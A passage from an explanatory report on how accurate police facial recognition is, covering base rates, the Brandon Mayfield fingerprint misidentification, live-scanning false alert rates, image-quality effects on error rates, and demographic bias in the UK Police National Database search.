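|---|---|---|---|
| 400 of 1,000 | 360 | 30 | 8% |
| 50 of 1,000 | 45 | 47.5 | 51% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 9 | 49.5 | 85% |

In general, if *p* is the share of searches in which the wanted person is in the gallery, and FNIR and FPIR are the false negative and false positive identification rates,

predictive value = *p*(1 − FNIR) / [*p*(1 − FNIR) + (1 − *p*) FPIR]

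This is Bayes' rule again, with *p* giving the prior odds. It makes the system look slightly better than it is, because a search for someone who is in the gallery can also return a stranger, and neither rate includes that mistake.

Without a threshold, every search returns candidates, and a better algorithm hardly helps. Suppose an algorithm always ranks the right person first whenever that person is in the gallery. If 400 of the 1,000 wanted people are in the gallery, the other 600 searches each put an innocent person first. If only 50 are, 950 searches do. A system with NIST's 0.1% miss rate can therefore still put an innocent person first in most searches. The reviewer has to recognise all those cases, and the scores may not help much. In the 2018 test, at least 10% of images often led to the right person but with scores so low that they looked like false positives.

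A police force that expands its gallery so that fewer offenders are missing from it can get worse results. Suppose the gallery grows from one million people to ten million, and the share of wanted people it includes rises from 40% to 60%. If comparisons are independent, a false positive identification rate of 5% would rise to about 40%. In 1,000 searches, each for a different wanted person, the system would now find 540 of the 600 people in the gallery instead of 360 of 400, but it would also return a stranger in about 160 searches instead of 30. The share of identifications that are false would rise from 8% to nearly 23%. A stricter threshold would reduce that share, but the system would miss some of those 540 people.

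POST notes that police in Britain have searched the passport database, which holds images of over 45 million people, almost three times as many faces as the national police database. A passport search is more likely to include the offender, but it also includes many more people who look like the offender and have never been arrested.

Police can't know *p*, the probability that the offender is in the gallery, while their cases are unsolved. They could estimate it from solved cases by checking how many offenders caught by other means were in the gallery at the time. The estimate would probably differ between burglaries, where many suspects have been arrested before, and crimes by visitors from abroad.

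### The fingerprint search that led to Brandon Mayfield

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and sent images of them abroad through Interpol. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) examines what the FBI did with one of those prints. It was written by the Office of the Inspector General, the US Justice Department's internal watchdog.

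An FBI examiner, Terry Green, marked seven features of the print for a computer search of databases that covered more than 47 million people. The software returned up to 20 candidates from each of three files. Green found no match among people fingerprinted for military service or government jobs, or among suspected terrorists. But the fourth of 20 candidates from the criminal file looked like a match. The print came from the left index finger of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Police had taken his prints in 1985, when he was a teenager, after arresting him for burglarizing a car. He was not convicted, but the prints stayed on file.

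Green did not yet know the candidate's name. He concluded that the prints came from the same finger and, as was normal in his unit, did not compare the rest of the list. John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years' experience, verified the identification, and Michael Wieners, a unit chief, agreed.

The two prints really were similar. Green charted 15 points where a ridge ended or split, and FBI examiners later used ten of the same points to identify the true source. The Office of the Inspector General found reports of prints from different people agreeing on eight or nine such points, but none agreeing on ten. If the chance of a resemblance this close were one in 47 million, a database of 47 million people would contain about one such person on average, and there would be a 63% chance that it contained at least one. The same resemblance would have been far stronger evidence against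 someone detectives already suspected.

The search also could not have returned a correct match, because the man who left the print was not in the database. The software returned the most similar prints from other people, as it was designed to do.

The examiners made the resemblance look stronger than it was. In blurred parts of the Madrid print, they saw five further features that the true source's finger did not have. Green had marked none of them for the search, before he saw Mayfield's print. The investigators concluded that the examiners had reasoned backwards, reading details of Mayfield's finger into the blurred parts. The upper left part of the Madrid print did not fit Mayfield at all, so the examiners decided that a different touch, perhaps by another person, had left it. Wieners said this part had given him "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted the explanation. Two other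 examiners who looked informally also noticed differences, but neither completed a comparison.

The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance and secretly searched his home and office. Agents learned that he was a Muslim, that his wife was an immigrant from Egypt, and that he had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. They found nothing that linked him to the bombings, and no sign that he had recently been abroad. On 13 April the FBI learned that the Spanish police laboratory had compared the prints and reached a negative result. It responded by sending an examiner to Madrid to explain the identification.

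In early May, journalists began asking about an American suspect. The FBI feared that Mayfield would flee, and on 6 May it arrested him as a material witness, a status that allows the government to hold someone whose testimony it wants. Mayfield denied that the print was his and asked for home detention, but the court sent him to jail. It also appointed an independent fingerprint expert, Kenneth Moses, who agreed with the FBI's identification on 19 May. The same day, Spanish police announced that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. Mayfield was released the next day after two weeks in jail, and on 24 May the FBI withdrew its identification. The government later paid $2 million to settle his lawsuit.

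Moses explained afterwards that he had never seen or read about two prints that shared eight features but came from different people. He was being honest, but his experience didn't apply to a database search, which selects people because their prints resemble the ones at the scene. Most of an examiner's career may involve suspects whom detectives found by other means. When such a suspect is innocent, there is no reason for their prints to look like the ones at the scene.

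Another examiner, Ken Smith, told the investigators about 25 to 30 mistaken identifications he encountered in 14 years on a certification board. All but one began with a computer search. This is suggestive, but it doesn't give an error rate, because nobody counted how many correct identifications began the same way.

Reviewers disagreed about why the examiners failed. An FBI panel of fingerprint experts partly blamed the examiners' confidence in the power of the search. The Inspector General's office rejected excessive faith in the technology as a cause and thought more careful examination could have prevented the mistake, despite the unusual resemblance between the prints. On either account, Massey's agreement added little because he already knew Green's answer. The court's expert was independent of the FBI, but the same resemblance misled him.

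### Errors per face and errors per alert

Live scanning reverses the proportions of the Mayfield search. It compares a very large number of probe images against a small gallery, and nearly all of the images show people who are not on the watchlist. Police can then calculate their error rate with either of two denominators.

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives a false alert rate of 0.0003% for the year to September 2025, which is ten false alerts divided by more than three million faces. Dividing the same ten errors by the 2,077 alerts gives about 0.5%. The first figure is close to a false positive identification rate, and the second is 100% minus the predictive value. Both are low, and the force says it arrested nobody because of a false alert. Officers did not stop four of the ten people, and spoke to the other six for less than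 five minutes each.

The choice of denominator matters more when alerts are rare. The Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the official results of the Australian trial already described, which ended on 31 October 2026 after 100 deployments. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, describes a British Transport Police pilot in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

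| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Share of faces | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 2024–25 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| Western Australia, 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| London railway stations | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

Western Australia published only the false-alert rate per face, 0.00065%, and described it as reflecting "a high level of system accuracy". Its system made about twice as many false alerts per face as London's, but more than six times as many per alert. The difference is larger per alert because London's cameras produced an alert for roughly every 1,400 faces, and Western Australia's for every 4,700. The alert rate also varied within the Australian trial. The Perth Royal Show, an agricultural fair, produced only 15 alerts from 223,749 faces, or one in about 15,000. If false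 alerts are equally common per face everywhere, an alert at a family event is more likely to be wrong than one outside a busy station.

The numbers of errors are small. If the alerts were independent, the 95% intervals for the share of alerts that were wrong would run from about 0.2% to 0.9% in London and from 1.4% to 5.8% in Western Australia, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The British Transport Police result is too small to compare with these, because a system whose alerts are usually right could easily get its only alert wrong. Still, the pilot produced no correct alerts even though its published error rate per face was the same as the Metropolitan Police's.

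The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) shows that one of six alerts in Cricklewood, London, on 3 August 2026 was false. It gives the false alert rate as 0.028% because it divides that one false alert by the 3,500 people who walked past. Such small percentages are easy to get wrong. For Uxbridge on 1 October, the record gives 0.00008%, but one false alert among 12,308 faces is 0.008%, a hundred times higher. Someone seems to have added a percent sign to the fraction without multiplying it by 100.

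The record also has a column for true alerts that are "unconfirmed". If the force counts these as correct in its annual figures, the predictive value could be somewhat lower than it appears.

Scanning three million faces in London in 2024–25 produced ten false alerts. The city's watchlists in 2026 mostly held between 17,000 and 19,000 people. If they held about 17,000 in 2024–25, the scans involved roughly 50 billion comparisons, with one false alert for every five billion. At the same rate, and if comparisons are independent, scanning the same faces against the 16.5 million records in the national police database would have produced nearly 10,000 false alerts.

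## Do laboratory error rates hold for the images used in real cases?

An error rate applies to the kind of images it was measured on. NIST's best-known results come from photographs taken under standard conditions, in which a cooperative person faces the camera. The National Academies report that, with police photographs of this kind, the leading algorithms of 2023 found the right person among 12 million in 99.9% of searches. They failed only when the person had a recent facial injury or had aged many years between photographs. Accuracy falls sharply in worse conditions, so the academies want every accuracy figure to come with a description of how the photographs were taken.

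Statisticians call a difference between the test data and the data used in practice a distribution shift. Police who overlook it may trust a search's results too much. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) identifies mistaken confidence in surveillance-quality probe images as one apparent factor in wrongful arrests.

### From a mugshot to a surveillance still

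Images from real cases differ from laboratory images most obviously in size. Luevano (2026) notes that the probe image in watchlist screening and forensic work may be only 16 to 32 pixels across. The software has to enlarge such a face to its usual 112 by 112 pixels. A face 16 pixels wide contains about 2% as many pixels as that, and enlarging it can't restore the missing detail.

A surveillance still usually has other faults. Movement blurs the picture, and a ceiling camera films people from above. The light may be poor, and sunglasses may hide the eyes. The gallery photograph it is compared with may be ten years old. Recorders also compress footage to save space, and a little more compression can suddenly remove the detail needed to identify a face. InsightFace, a developer of face recognition software, describes tests in which several common compression methods preserved identity at about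 1,000 bytes per image but failed at 512.

NIST has added some harder images to its tests. *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* (Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher, 2025) reports that 14% of the images in NIST's dataset now come from webcams at service desks. These are still very different from images taken on a rainy street at night. Developers also rarely train their algorithms on images from the place where a customer will use them, so the training and test images can both leave out the same conditions.

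### What happens to the scores

Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, measured how a threshold chosen for good photographs performs on bad ones. They used recent mugshot-quality photographs of 2,123 men as probe images and searched for each man with and without his older photographs in the gallery. In one set of tests, the gallery held two photographs each of 12,926 men. They set the threshold at 0.495, which made the two kinds of error equally common for sharp images. Then they shrank the probe images to 18 or 14 pixels across, enlarged them, and repeated the searches.

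| Probe image | Men in the gallery accepted, threshold 0.495 | Men not in the gallery rejected, threshold 0.495 | Best threshold for this quality | Accepted / rejected at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.495 | 99.8% / 99.8% |
| 18 pixels | 33.0% | 100% | 0.373 | 89.5% / 89.2% |
| 14 pixels | 0.9% | 100% | 0.322 | 64.4% / 65.1% |

With the worst images, the system at its original threshold never matched anyone outside the gallery, but it also rejected more than 99% of the men who were in it. A report that gave only the false positive identification rate would show an error rate of zero and omit these misses.

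Lowering the threshold helps, but setting it correctly requires knowing in advance how bad each probe image will be. NIST notes that a system normally applies one fixed threshold because it cannot adjust to the person in the picture. Even with the ideal threshold for 14-pixel images, about a third of the answers were wrong, because the correct men's scores had fallen into the range of strangers' scores.

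Criminal investigators usually set no threshold. Without one, poor images cause a different error, in which the wrong person ranks first. In *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) searched for people who were all in the gallery and counted how often this happened. As they blurred or shrank the probe images, the right people's scores fell while the wrong people's scores hardly changed. With one algorithm and images of 28 by 28 pixels, the wrong person ranked first in more than 10% of searches for women. Bhatta and colleagues call this a false positive identification rate, but this report uses that term for searches for people who are not in the gallery.

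The reviewer who has to reject that stranger works from the same poor-quality image. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) studies how low resolution affects people's accuracy in such comparisons.

### The Cuellar experiment

Cuellar, To and Mehrotra tested more kinds of image damage in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025). They used StyleGAN3, an image generator, to create 50,000 faces of people who do not exist, and a second program to label each face by sex and race. After removing children and faces that the editing software could not process, they had about 44,000.

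From these they drew a gallery of 167 faces, chosen to resemble the racial and gender make-up of the United States, and 167 probe faces. Of the probe faces, 83 were in the gallery and 84 were not. The researchers changed one property of the probe images at a time: contrast, brightness, motion blur, pose or resolution. Software using ArcFace, a well-known open-source face recognition model, then searched the gallery and returned every face that passed the threshold its developers recommend. The researchers ran the experiment 256 times with new samples to see how much the results varied.

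The software missed the right face more often as the images got worse, especially with blur and low resolution. False positives were much rarer, peaking at about a twentieth of the peak miss rate. They were most common when the images were close to their original quality, although low contrast and high brightness could also produce many. Error rates were higher for women and Black people, and highest for Black women. As the images got worse, the gaps between groups narrowed for false positives and widened for misses.

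Cuellar and colleagues suggest that image degradation acts as "a kind of natural filter" against false positives. They warn that mistaken matches are most likely when an image looks ideal, which is also when an investigator is least likely to doubt the result. This fits Pangelinan's results at a fixed threshold, but the filter works only when the system applies a threshold. Bhatta's results suggest that in a search without one, a poor image makes a stranger more likely to top the list.

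### What 167 artificial faces cannot show

The gallery held only 167 faces. If one search in 1,000 returned a stranger from a gallery that size, and comparisons were independent, a search of the 16.5 million records in Britain's national police database would return about 100 strangers. It is also unclear whether the study's false positive rate is per search or per comparison, which could change the rate by a factor of more than 100.

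The probe images of people in the gallery were edited copies of their gallery pictures. In a real search, the two pictures come from different cameras on different days, and the person may have aged or grown a beard. The experiment included none of these differences, so its miss rates for lightly degraded images are probably too low. Its miss rates for the worst images may be too high, because the researchers made the software process pictures in which it could not find a face, and many real systems would reject those pictures.

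The effect of artificial faces on false positives is less clear. The generator's settings pulled faces towards an average, which could have added false positives by making strangers look too similar. But the gallery contained no known siblings or twins, so the test left out errors caused by close relatives. Cuellar and colleagues acknowledge that the generator may produce too narrow a range of faces. At the Census proportions they aimed for, each gallery would have had about 20 Black faces, roughly ten of them women.

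The researchers varied each kind of damage separately, so the study shows which kinds affect one algorithm most. But real images usually have several faults at once, and the researchers did not test combinations. The study's percentages should not be used to predict the accuracy of a police search.

### Is face recognition more accurate than fingerprint comparison?

Cuellar and colleagues also compare published error rates from three forensic methods:

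| Error | Faces (software) | Fingerprints (examiners) | Firearms (examiners) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1.01% |
| False negatives | 0.06% | 7.5% | 0.37% |

On these figures, face recognition makes a thousandth as many false positives as fingerprint examiners. Cuellar and colleagues note that the face images were of high quality and that critics have found fault with the studies behind the table. The table therefore can't support the paper's conclusion that face recognition remains substantially more accurate than many traditional methods "even under the most challenging conditions".

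The face recognition figures come from NIST's one-to-one tests of software. In such tests, the tester largely determines the false positive rate by choosing a threshold, such as one that gives one false match in a million, and then measures the misses. The fingerprint examiners' 0.1% false positive rate had to be measured, because an examiner's error rate can't be set in advance.

The pairs of samples also differed in difficulty. The non-matching fingerprints were lookalikes from a database of 58 million people, whereas NIST's one-to-one tests mostly pair strangers without regard to resemblance. An algorithm that falsely matches one pair in a million would match a face to about 58 of 58 million strangers. If testers built their non-matching pairs from those 58 faces, the same algorithm would accept every pair, for a false match rate of 100%. Another algorithm might reject some of them, but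 the test would still be far harder than the one in the table.

The fingerprint examiners also worked with smudged marks. Both groups of examiners could answer "inconclusive", which lowers their published false positive rates. The examiners' figures cover the people who make the decision, while the face recognition figures leave out the human reviewer.

Software may well beat examiners at comparing two clear passport photographs of strangers. For poor images, the evidence suggests that software misses more matches. With Pangelinan's fixed threshold, it missed 67% of the men at 18 pixels, while the fingerprint examiners' miss rate was 7.5%. Those tasks aren't equivalent either. A fair comparison would test each method on casework samples and lookalikes from a database search, and would score the final decision of the whole procedure.

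### When police edit the probe image

Some probe images are not original photographs of the suspect. Cuellar and colleagues cite a case in which an officer pasted facial features from sharper pictures into a poor image of a suspect before searching. The similarity score therefore partly measured resemblance to whoever supplied the features. King (2023) describes another case in which the probe image came from a PDF scan of a fake driving licence dropped at the scene.

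Cropping a picture or correcting its brightness is less drastic, and might improve a search. But the published error rate doesn't apply to an edited picture unless someone has tested the same edit on pictures of known people. The Center on Privacy & Technology lists manipulated images among the sources of error in American police searches. At a minimum, police should keep the original picture and record every change, so that someone else can repeat the search without the edits.

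### What tests on real footage exist?

In *Human oversight of Facial Recognition Technology in forensic applications*, White, Towler and colleagues told the UK Parliament in September 2021, "We do not know the accuracy of FRT in realistic applied settings." They said that standard tests understate the errors in most forensic uses, and that hardly anyone had tested the software together with the people who use it. Four years later, Canmetin and colleagues wrote that research on real-world performance was still missing, partly because independent researchers struggle to get access.

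The 2025 and 2026 studies by Cuellar and Pangelinan narrow the gap between laboratory tests and real cases, but both used good pictures that had been artificially degraded. Pangelinan's team also tested only Black men, and their largest gallery was about a thousandth the size of NIST's. Artificial degradation is a doubtful substitute for real degradation. InsightFace describes a study in which the artificial method that did best on standard test photographs could be the wrong choice for faces that were small to begin with.

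Live scanning has produced more field data, but those results don't apply to a still from a shop's camera. No public test of retrospective searches seems to combine real surveillance footage, a national-scale gallery and trained reviewers.

### Why a confidence interval does not help

A confidence interval allows for luck in a test of limited size, but not for a change in the images. Let *ê* be the error rate that a test measured, *e*₁ the true rate for images like those in the test, and *e*₂ the true rate for images in real cases. Then

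*ê* − *e*₂ = (*ê* − *e*₁) + (*e*₁ − *e*₂)

The first bracket is sampling error. The interval estimates its size, which tends to shrink as the test grows. The second bracket is the shift, which does not change when the tester adds more images.

Pangelinan's results show how much image quality can change an error rate. At the fixed threshold, the system missed about 0.2% of men in sharp images, with an upper 95% bound of about 0.4% based on the 2,123 men tested. For 14-pixel images, the miss rate was 99.1%. Testing another million men with sharp photographs would have moved the bound closer to 0.2%, but it would not have helped a detective estimate the miss rate for a blurred image. Cuellar's 256 replications have the same limitation, because they measure how results vary between samples from one face generator.

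### Testing on the right pictures

The most direct remedy is to test the system on images like those in real cases. White and colleagues recommend that each organisation do this with its own images, procedures and staff. A police force could ask volunteers to walk past local shop cameras, then search for them in a gallery that contains their older photographs. This assumes that the volunteers and cameras resemble the people and cameras in future cases. It is also expensive, and volunteers may behave differently from someone trying to hide their face.

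An easier improvement is to report a separate error rate for each level of image quality. Bhatta and colleagues note that blur and resolution are easy to estimate, so an investigator could look up the rate for a given probe image. This assumes that images with the same quality rating are equally hard to match, which isn't always true. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) describes tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency in which poor quality scores did not always predict matching failures.

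### Reusing old test results

If rates by quality level exist, a police force can reweight them to fit its own cases without running a new test. The expected error rate is

*e*₂ = Σ *w*(*q*) × *e*(*q*)

where *e*(*q*) is the error rate at quality level *q* and *w*(*q*) is the share of the force's probe images at that level. The table below uses Pangelinan's miss rates at the fixed threshold, with invented shares.

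| Probe image | Miss rate | Share in the old test | Share in casework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.2% | 90% | 20% |
| 18 pixels | 67.0% | 9% | 50% |
| 14 pixels | 99.1% | 1% | 30% |
| Overall miss rate | | 7% | 63% |

The calculation assumes that the error rate within each quality level is the same in casework as in the test. If the 18-pixel test images show men facing the camera in good light and the casework images show people looking at the floor, the estimated error rate will be too low. Reweighting also can't estimate the error rate for a quality level that the test left out, and it is unreliable when the test has few images at a level. If the old test had 2,000 images, only 20 would be 14-pixel images, and those 20 would carry 30% of the weight in the new estimate.

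A prediction set is a list of candidates whose length varies from search to search, so that it includes the right person with a stated probability, such as 95%. To set the cut-off for the list, a tester runs 999 searches for people known to be in the gallery and records the right person's score each time. The cut-off is the 50th lowest score, and the system returns everyone who reaches it. If the next search is for someone in the gallery and is interchangeable with the 999, the list will include the right person at least 95% of the time.

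The method is attractive because, when the tester has set the cut-off with similar images, a hard image produces a long list, and the detective can see from its length that the search has ruled out few people. But the guarantee no longer holds when the case images differ from those used to set the cut-off. With Pangelinan's images, a cut-off that kept 99.8% of the right men when the images were sharp kept 0.9% of them at 14 pixels. The guarantee also does not cover searches for people who are not in the gallery, and it is an average over many searches, so it may fail badly for one type of image while holding overall.

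### When the system should return nothing

Developers can declare limits on the images their software accepts, such as a minimum face size and a maximum head angle, and have it refuse any image outside them. This protects people only if the limits cover the causes of errors and investigators can't override a refusal. Investigators also lose leads when images are refused, some of which would have been correct.

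Pangelinan and colleagues tested a way to reject unreliable matches without measuring image quality. They ran each search with ten separately trained versions of one algorithm and accepted the top candidate only if all ten agreed. With 14-pixel images, they accepted the top candidate for 33% of the men who were in the gallery and rejected it for 98.4% of those who were not. Across their galleries, when the man was present and all ten versions agreed on a face in searches with these images, the face was his in 97% to 99% of cases.

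These figures depend on how often the wanted person is in the gallery. In 1,000 searches with 14-pixel images, 50 of them for men in the gallery, the rule would produce about 16 correct identifications and 15 false ones, so about half would be wrong. The ideal score threshold would do much worse, accepting more than 300 strangers. Because the ten versions shared the same design and training photographs, a larger gallery might contain a lookalike whom all of them mistake for the wanted person, as one fingerprint misled several examiners in the Mayfield case.

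Checking how a candidate's other photographs rank can also help to show that the wanted person is missing from the gallery. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) found that when the wanted person is in the gallery, their other photographs tend to rank near the top too, while a lookalike's tend to rank lower. The check can help only if the gallery holds several photographs of each candidate.

### After an update

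A test result can go out of date even if the cases stay the same. A software update may change the scores, so that an old threshold no longer gives the same error rates, and a new camera may change the images. White and colleagues therefore call for regular testing in actual use.

London's live scanning shows how much results can change. Canmetin and colleagues cite an independent review of the Metropolitan Police's early trials, in which reviewers could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct. By 2024–25 the force counted more than 99% of its alerts as correct. The matches were checked in different ways, so the two figures do not measure the improvement exactly, but nobody should use the first to describe the current system. Good results from old software may not describe the current system either. Repeated tests are comparable only if nothing important changes between them, so police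 need to know when a supplier alters the software. They can detect a change in the algorithm by rerunning a stored set of images, but they need new images to see the effect of a new camera.

### Is this case inside the tested range?

DNA analysts face the same problem, because mixtures vary in several ways at once. *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a review for NIST by Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024), uses the term "factor space" for the range of conditions that can affect a result. Each factor, such as the number of people in the mixture or the amount of DNA, is one dimension of the space. Each validation test and each case is a point in this space. Error rates from tests close to the case are relevant to it, but if there are no such tests, the analyst has to extrapolate.

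A case can lie within the tested range of every factor and still be outside the evidence. A laboratory might have tested three-person mixtures with plenty of DNA and two-person mixtures with very little. A three-person mixture with very little DNA has a familiar number of people and a familiar amount of DNA, but the laboratory has never tested the combination. The same check works for a face search, as in this invented example:

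| Factor | Tested range | Probe image in the case | Inside the range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the face | 30 pixels or more | 35 pixels | Yes |
| Angle of the head | Up to 30° | 25° | Yes |
| Age of the gallery photograph | Up to 10 years | 9 years | Yes |
| Small, turned face and old photograph together | Not tested | Present | No |

Nobody can test every combination thoroughly. Five factors with four levels each give 1,024 combinations, and showing that the error rate is below 1% in each would take about 300 error-free trials per combination, or more than 300,000 in total. Testers have to concentrate on the combinations that are common in casework and assume that accuracy changes smoothly between them. That assumption may not always hold. In Pangelinan's results, reducing the face from 18 pixels to 14 cut the share of men accepted from 33% to less than 1%.

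Outsiders can check whether laboratory error rates hold for a real case only if laboratories publish their tests with the conditions of each sample. Laboratories often had not done this for DNA mixtures. The 2021 draft of NIST's review found too little public data to assess reliability independently, according to the news site HSToday. Police face searches are further behind, because a defendant may not learn which probe image police used. When a case falls outside the tested range, a detective can accurately tell a judge only that the error rate is unknown, even if the supplier advertises 99.9% accuracy.

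## Who bears the errors when the threshold is changed?

Even with sharp pictures, an algorithm can make far more mistakes about some groups of people than about others, and the size of the gap depends on the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses. Missing an offender harms past and future victims, while a false positive harms a stranger whose photograph happened to be in the gallery.

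A system normally applies one threshold to everybody, although pairs of strangers in some groups get higher similarity scores than pairs in others. The overall false positive identification rate is an average weighted by each group's share of searches, so a group with few searches can have a very high rate that barely changes the overall one. This happened with the face search on Britain's Police National Database.

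### Testing the police algorithm

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test results says that police run about 25,000 face searches a month on the database, which holds about 19 million custody images. Cognitec supplies the software. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested it for the Home Office and describes the tests in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

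The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, most of them from agencies that supply actors and extras. Police cadets made up the under-18s. The gallery held about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 for each sex in three ethnic groups. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photographs were in the gallery and 3,914 for volunteers whose photographs were not. Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. With a threshold, the results were:

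| Threshold | Wanted people missed | False positives, all searches | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

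At a threshold of 0.80, the average false positive identification rate of 2.7% describes no ethnic group well. Even separate averages for race and sex are misleading. The rate was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men, but the difference came from Black women, whose rate was 9.9%, against 0.4% for Black men. Asian women had a lower rate (3.0%) than Asian men (5.3%), and white women's rate was only 0.1%.

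The average also depends on whom police search for. The laboratory's volunteers were fairly evenly divided between groups, whereas in the arrest figures it cites, about 1% of the people arrested are Black women and 69% are white men. Weighting the groups by their share of arrests would lower the average at a threshold of 0.80 from 2.7% to about 0.6%, but Black women's rate would still be 9.9%.

News reports often say that the false positive rate was almost 100 times higher for Black women than for white women. That ratio is very uncertain, because the white women's rate of 0.1% has a standard error just as large. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 reduces the ratio to about five but widens the gap between the two rates from 10 percentage points to 57, so someone who looked only at the ratio might think the system had become fairer.

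Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 finds five more people in every 1,000 searches for someone in the gallery. In every 1,000 searches for someone who is not in it, the same change adds 286 false positives if the people sought are Black women, and 16 if they are white men.

Misses had a different pattern from false positives. At a threshold of 0.90, there were no false positives and so no disparity in them, but the software missed 17% of Black men and 1% of Asian men.

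A false match puts an innocent person in the gallery at risk, usually someone from the same group as the person in the probe image. The laboratory calculated who would be ranked first at a threshold of 0.70 in searches for people who are not in the gallery, assuming the probe images had the same mix of people as arrests. Black women would make up 9% of those wrongly ranked first, about nine times their share of the probe images.

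These figures do not apply directly to the national database, because the test gallery held equal numbers from each group. If the database has the same demographic makeup as arrests, it holds about 190,000 images of Black women and 13 million of white men, compared with 30,000 of each in the test. More images mean more lookalikes, so the actual false positive rates are probably higher for every group. The gap between groups could be narrower than in the test, because the number of images of white men increases the most.

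### Who knew about the bias, and when?

Most of the history comes from police documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey and reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The Home Office had some warning in 2022, when it tested an updated version of the software. The update returned seven times as many correct matches as the old version, but it produced more false positives for women than for men, and its performance varied between racial groups. The Home Office commissioned independent testing in the winter of 2023.

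In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the laboratory had found that incorrect matches were more likely in searches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

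The public did not know about this in 2025, when the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" face searches. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that the inspectors wanted forces to check images against the database before closing any investigation.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias in late November 2025. The Home Office published the test results on 4 December. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), issued the next day, deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said it was "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. Wilding and Boffey revealed the reversal of the threshold a week later.

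The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to disclose which threshold police were using. The Home Office summary says that at the police setting the algorithm found the right person in over 99% of searches for people in the gallery. Compared with the laboratory's results, that suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the false positive rate for Black women was at least 9.9%. The summary says only that the algorithm was more likely to return people from some groups incorrectly "in a limited set of circumstances".

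### What did the higher threshold cost the police?

According to the council's documents, the higher threshold cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is 10,500 fewer searches returning a potential match each month. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave them results "of limited benefit". If many of the lost results were correct, offenders who might have been caught went free.

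But the fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many correct leads the police lost. Two invented examples fit it equally well:

| In 1,000 searches | Correct results, low threshold | False results, low threshold | Correct results, high threshold | False results, high threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 wanted people are in the gallery | 360 | 200 | 140 | 0 |
| 150 wanted people are in the gallery | 149 | 411 | 140 | 0 |

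In the first example, the higher threshold loses 220 correct results, and the police have a strong case for reversing the increase. In the second, it loses nine correct results, and nearly all the results the forces lost were lists of innocent people.

The laboratory's test doesn't show which example is closer to the truth. Even at the strictest threshold reported, the system missed only 8% of wanted people, but the test used sharp photographs, and a strict threshold misses far more people when images are blurred. The police could have found out by sampling the results that disappeared and checking how many had led to the right person. Wilding and Boffey mention no such check.

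### Does human review remove the bias?

The Home Office argues that the algorithm makes no decisions, and that review by two people and the need for other evidence protect the public from its bias. After the test, police reissued their training and guidance. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database.

That last fact offers limited reassurance, because a force can report only the mistakes it discovers. Nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match. The APCC (2025), which represents the commissioners who oversee police forces, said that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards and that the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design". Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, asked whether the technology was useful only if its users accepted racial and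 gender bias. He called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

Review can greatly reduce the number of mistakes without changing the ratio between groups' error rates. Suppose reviewers wrongly accept a stranger in one of every 100 false results, whatever the person's race or sex. At a threshold of 0.80, the share of searches for absent people that end in a false identification falls from 9.9% to 0.099% for Black women, and from 0.1% to 0.001% for white women. Both rates are much lower, but the ratio between them is the same. To reduce it, reviewers would have to be more accurate with Black women's faces than with white women's. The laboratory did not test reviewers, so its results offer no evidence that they are.

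### How other algorithms compare

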